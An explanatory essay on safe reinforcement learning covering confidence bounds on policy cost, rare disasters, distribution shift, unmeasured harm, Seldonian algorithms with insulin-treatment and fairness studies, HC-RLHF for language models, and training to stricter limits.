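Suppose a developer tests a finished policy on 100 new episodes and finds an average cost of 23, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 15/√100 = 1.5, so a 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 20 to 26, and the policy may or may not meet a limit of 25. With 400 episodes and the same average and standard deviation, the interval narrows to about 21.5 to 24.5. Either interval applies only to the policy tested, and training with another seed may produce a policy with a very different cost.

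Rare disasters make such confidence intervals unreliable. If one episode in 100 has a cost of 3,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the true average is 30. There is a 37% chance that 100 test episodes include no disaster. Every measured cost is then zero, so the average and the width of the interval are also zero, and the developer would conclude with apparent certainty that the policy is harmless.

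Counting disasters is a less misleading way to estimate the risk. If none occur in n independent episodes, the developer can be 95% confident that the probability of a disaster is below about 3/n per episode. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a disaster, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

### The environment changes

Suppose the robot's average cost is 10 on dry floors and 60 on wet ones. If floors are wet in 20% of training episodes, the average is 20. If they are wet in 40% of episodes in use, the average rises to 30 and the robot breaks its limit, even though it behaves the same on each kind of floor. More test episodes from the old environment would not reveal the problem.

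A language model's environment is the mix of prompts it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* warns that harmful prompts may become more common after training, or that users may rephrase them to evade detection. Chittepu and colleagues also warn that a multiplier calibrated on one set of prompts may not suit the prompts the model receives in use.

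An agent that keeps updating its multipliers while in use, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, can respond to some changes, but only after cost has risen.

### Harm that the cost does not count

If a delivery robot has a limit on steps in marked hazard areas, steps across an unmarked playground don't count toward it. The robot may even cross the playground more often than a robot with no limit, because the limit keeps it off its usual route. The count of hazard steps can be accurate and within the limit while children are in danger.

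The same can happen with a learned harm score. If the model that scores answers fails to detect some kind of harmful advice, training won't penalize that advice as harmful, and will encourage it if it earns a high reward. Tests on new prompts with the same scoring model will miss it too, so finding it requires a separate check, such as having people read the answers.

### Do penalties avoid these problems?

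A fixed penalty on total cost has the same four weaknesses. It penalizes a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten as much as a cost of 25 in every episode, and it relies on the same samples, training environment and definition of cost.

Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed penalties because developers find out only after training whether the policy meets the requirement. The objection is fair, but constrained training requires the same check. A Lagrangian method pushes the policy toward the limit itself, so a small error or change can put the policy over it. A policy trained with a fixed penalty may end up well below the limit or far above it.

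### Releasing a policy only if it passes a test

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make the final check part of the training algorithm. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g, which is above zero when a solution breaks the requirement, and a maximum failure probability δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must then satisfy

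$$P\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

It usually works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to train a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at or below zero, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

In the example with an average cost of 23 and a standard deviation of 15, g is the average cost minus 25. With 100 test episodes, the 95% upper bound on the average cost is about 25.5, which is above 25, so the algorithm returns no solution. With 400 episodes, the bound is about 24.2, so the algorithm releases the policy.

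The split matters because training favours candidates that look good on the training data, partly by luck. Testing more candidates on the same test data has a similar effect. If a developer tests 20 unsafe candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who gets "No Solution Found" therefore can't simply keep trying new candidates on that data.

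The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe solution. It does not mean that 95% of released solutions are safe. If every candidate were unsafe, the procedure would reject at least 95% of them, but all those it released would be unsafe.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the statistical test. Student's t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is badly wrong for the robot with one disaster in 100 episodes. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume a bell curve, but it requires a known maximum cost. If that maximum is 3,000, even a developer who measured an average cost of zero would need about 21,600 episodes to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 25.

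Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithm on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could change the treatment only if a test gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. Over 200 trials it never made low blood sugar more common, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm, whose reward penalised low blood sugar, often made it more common. The standard algorithm chose the policy with the highest estimated reward, so estimation errors could make it choose a bad policy even if the developer had set the penalty well. A constrained method that relied on the same estimates without a test would have the same weakness.

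### Testing fairness

The 2019 study also predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% probability.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to the later effects of decisions. Its algorithm, ELF, trains a classifier using records of an earlier classifier's predictions and what happened to people afterwards. ELF reweights those records to estimate the effects of a new classifier without deploying it. If the old classifier made a recorded prediction with probability 50% and the new one would make it with probability 80%, the record counts 1.6 times.

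One test of ELF used data about young people in US foster care. The classifier predicted who would find a full-time job, and its effects on both Black and White youth had to be at least as good as those of the existing classifier, with 90% confidence for each group. In 500 trials at each data set size, ELF never returned an unfair classifier. With fewer than 1,000 records it returned nothing, and with 4,096 it returned a classifier 91% of the time. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for rival methods, but the gap narrowed with more data.

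The competing methods always failed at least one group, but this is weak evidence against them because they were enforcing other definitions of fairness. Weber and colleagues generated the later effects with a formula, so the test shows that the statistics work but not that the classifier would help real people. The guarantee assumes that the world has not changed since the data were collected, which is a strong assumption when the effects take years to observe.

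### Testing a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. During training, HC-RLHF limits the average harm score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose the limit is 0, the standard deviation is 4, each training batch has 64 answers and the final test uses 4,000. At 90% confidence, the published formula requires an average harm score of about −2.8 or lower in training, while the final test requires only about −0.08 or lower. A candidate model that meets the training requirement therefore has a wide margin on the final test.

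In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That is just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the permitted 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so the experiment shows that cautious training worked but not whether the test catches unsafe models.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The caution did not seem to make answers less useful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

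HC-RLHF tests the average of a learned harm score, so it can still release a model that gives rare, very harmful answers. A developer could instead label each answer safe or unsafe and use a Seldonian test to check, for example, whether the proportion of unsafe answers is below 1%. Chittepu and colleagues mention RAD, a later method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

Returning no solution is safe only if whatever is used instead is safe. A patient can stay on the current insulin treatment, but a developer who goes back to the original language model may end up with a more harmful one.

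### Training to a stricter limit

A developer can also leave a margin for error by training with a lower limit than the real one. The size of the margin depends on what it has to cover. For the policy with a standard deviation of 15, an average of about 22.5 is low enough to pass a test of 100 episodes against a limit of 25.

Controlling the tail may take a much larger margin. Costs can't be negative, so the average over the worst 10% of episodes (the CVaR) is at most ten times the overall average, and an overall average of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25. Tetteh and Fleming found that a smaller margin was enough on two running tasks. Training SAC with a multiplier to a limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25 kept the CVaR within 25, though they tried only one seed. On one of the tasks the return was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC, so controlling the tail by lowering the limit on the average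 can sacrifice a lot of return.

A margin can also cover a foreseeable change in the environment. If wet floors may become twice as common, the robot's average cost could rise from 20 to 30. Training to a limit of about 16.7 would keep the average within 25 after the change, if the robot's costs on wet and dry floors fell by the same proportion.

The cost can include the margin. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot incurs cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and this distance is larger than the collision distance. The robot therefore learns from near misses, which are easier to estimate than collisions because they are more common.

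A safety margin of any size does not protect against harm that the cost function leaves out. Lowering the limit on marked hazard areas from 25 to 5 further increases the delivery robot's incentive to cross the unmarked playground.
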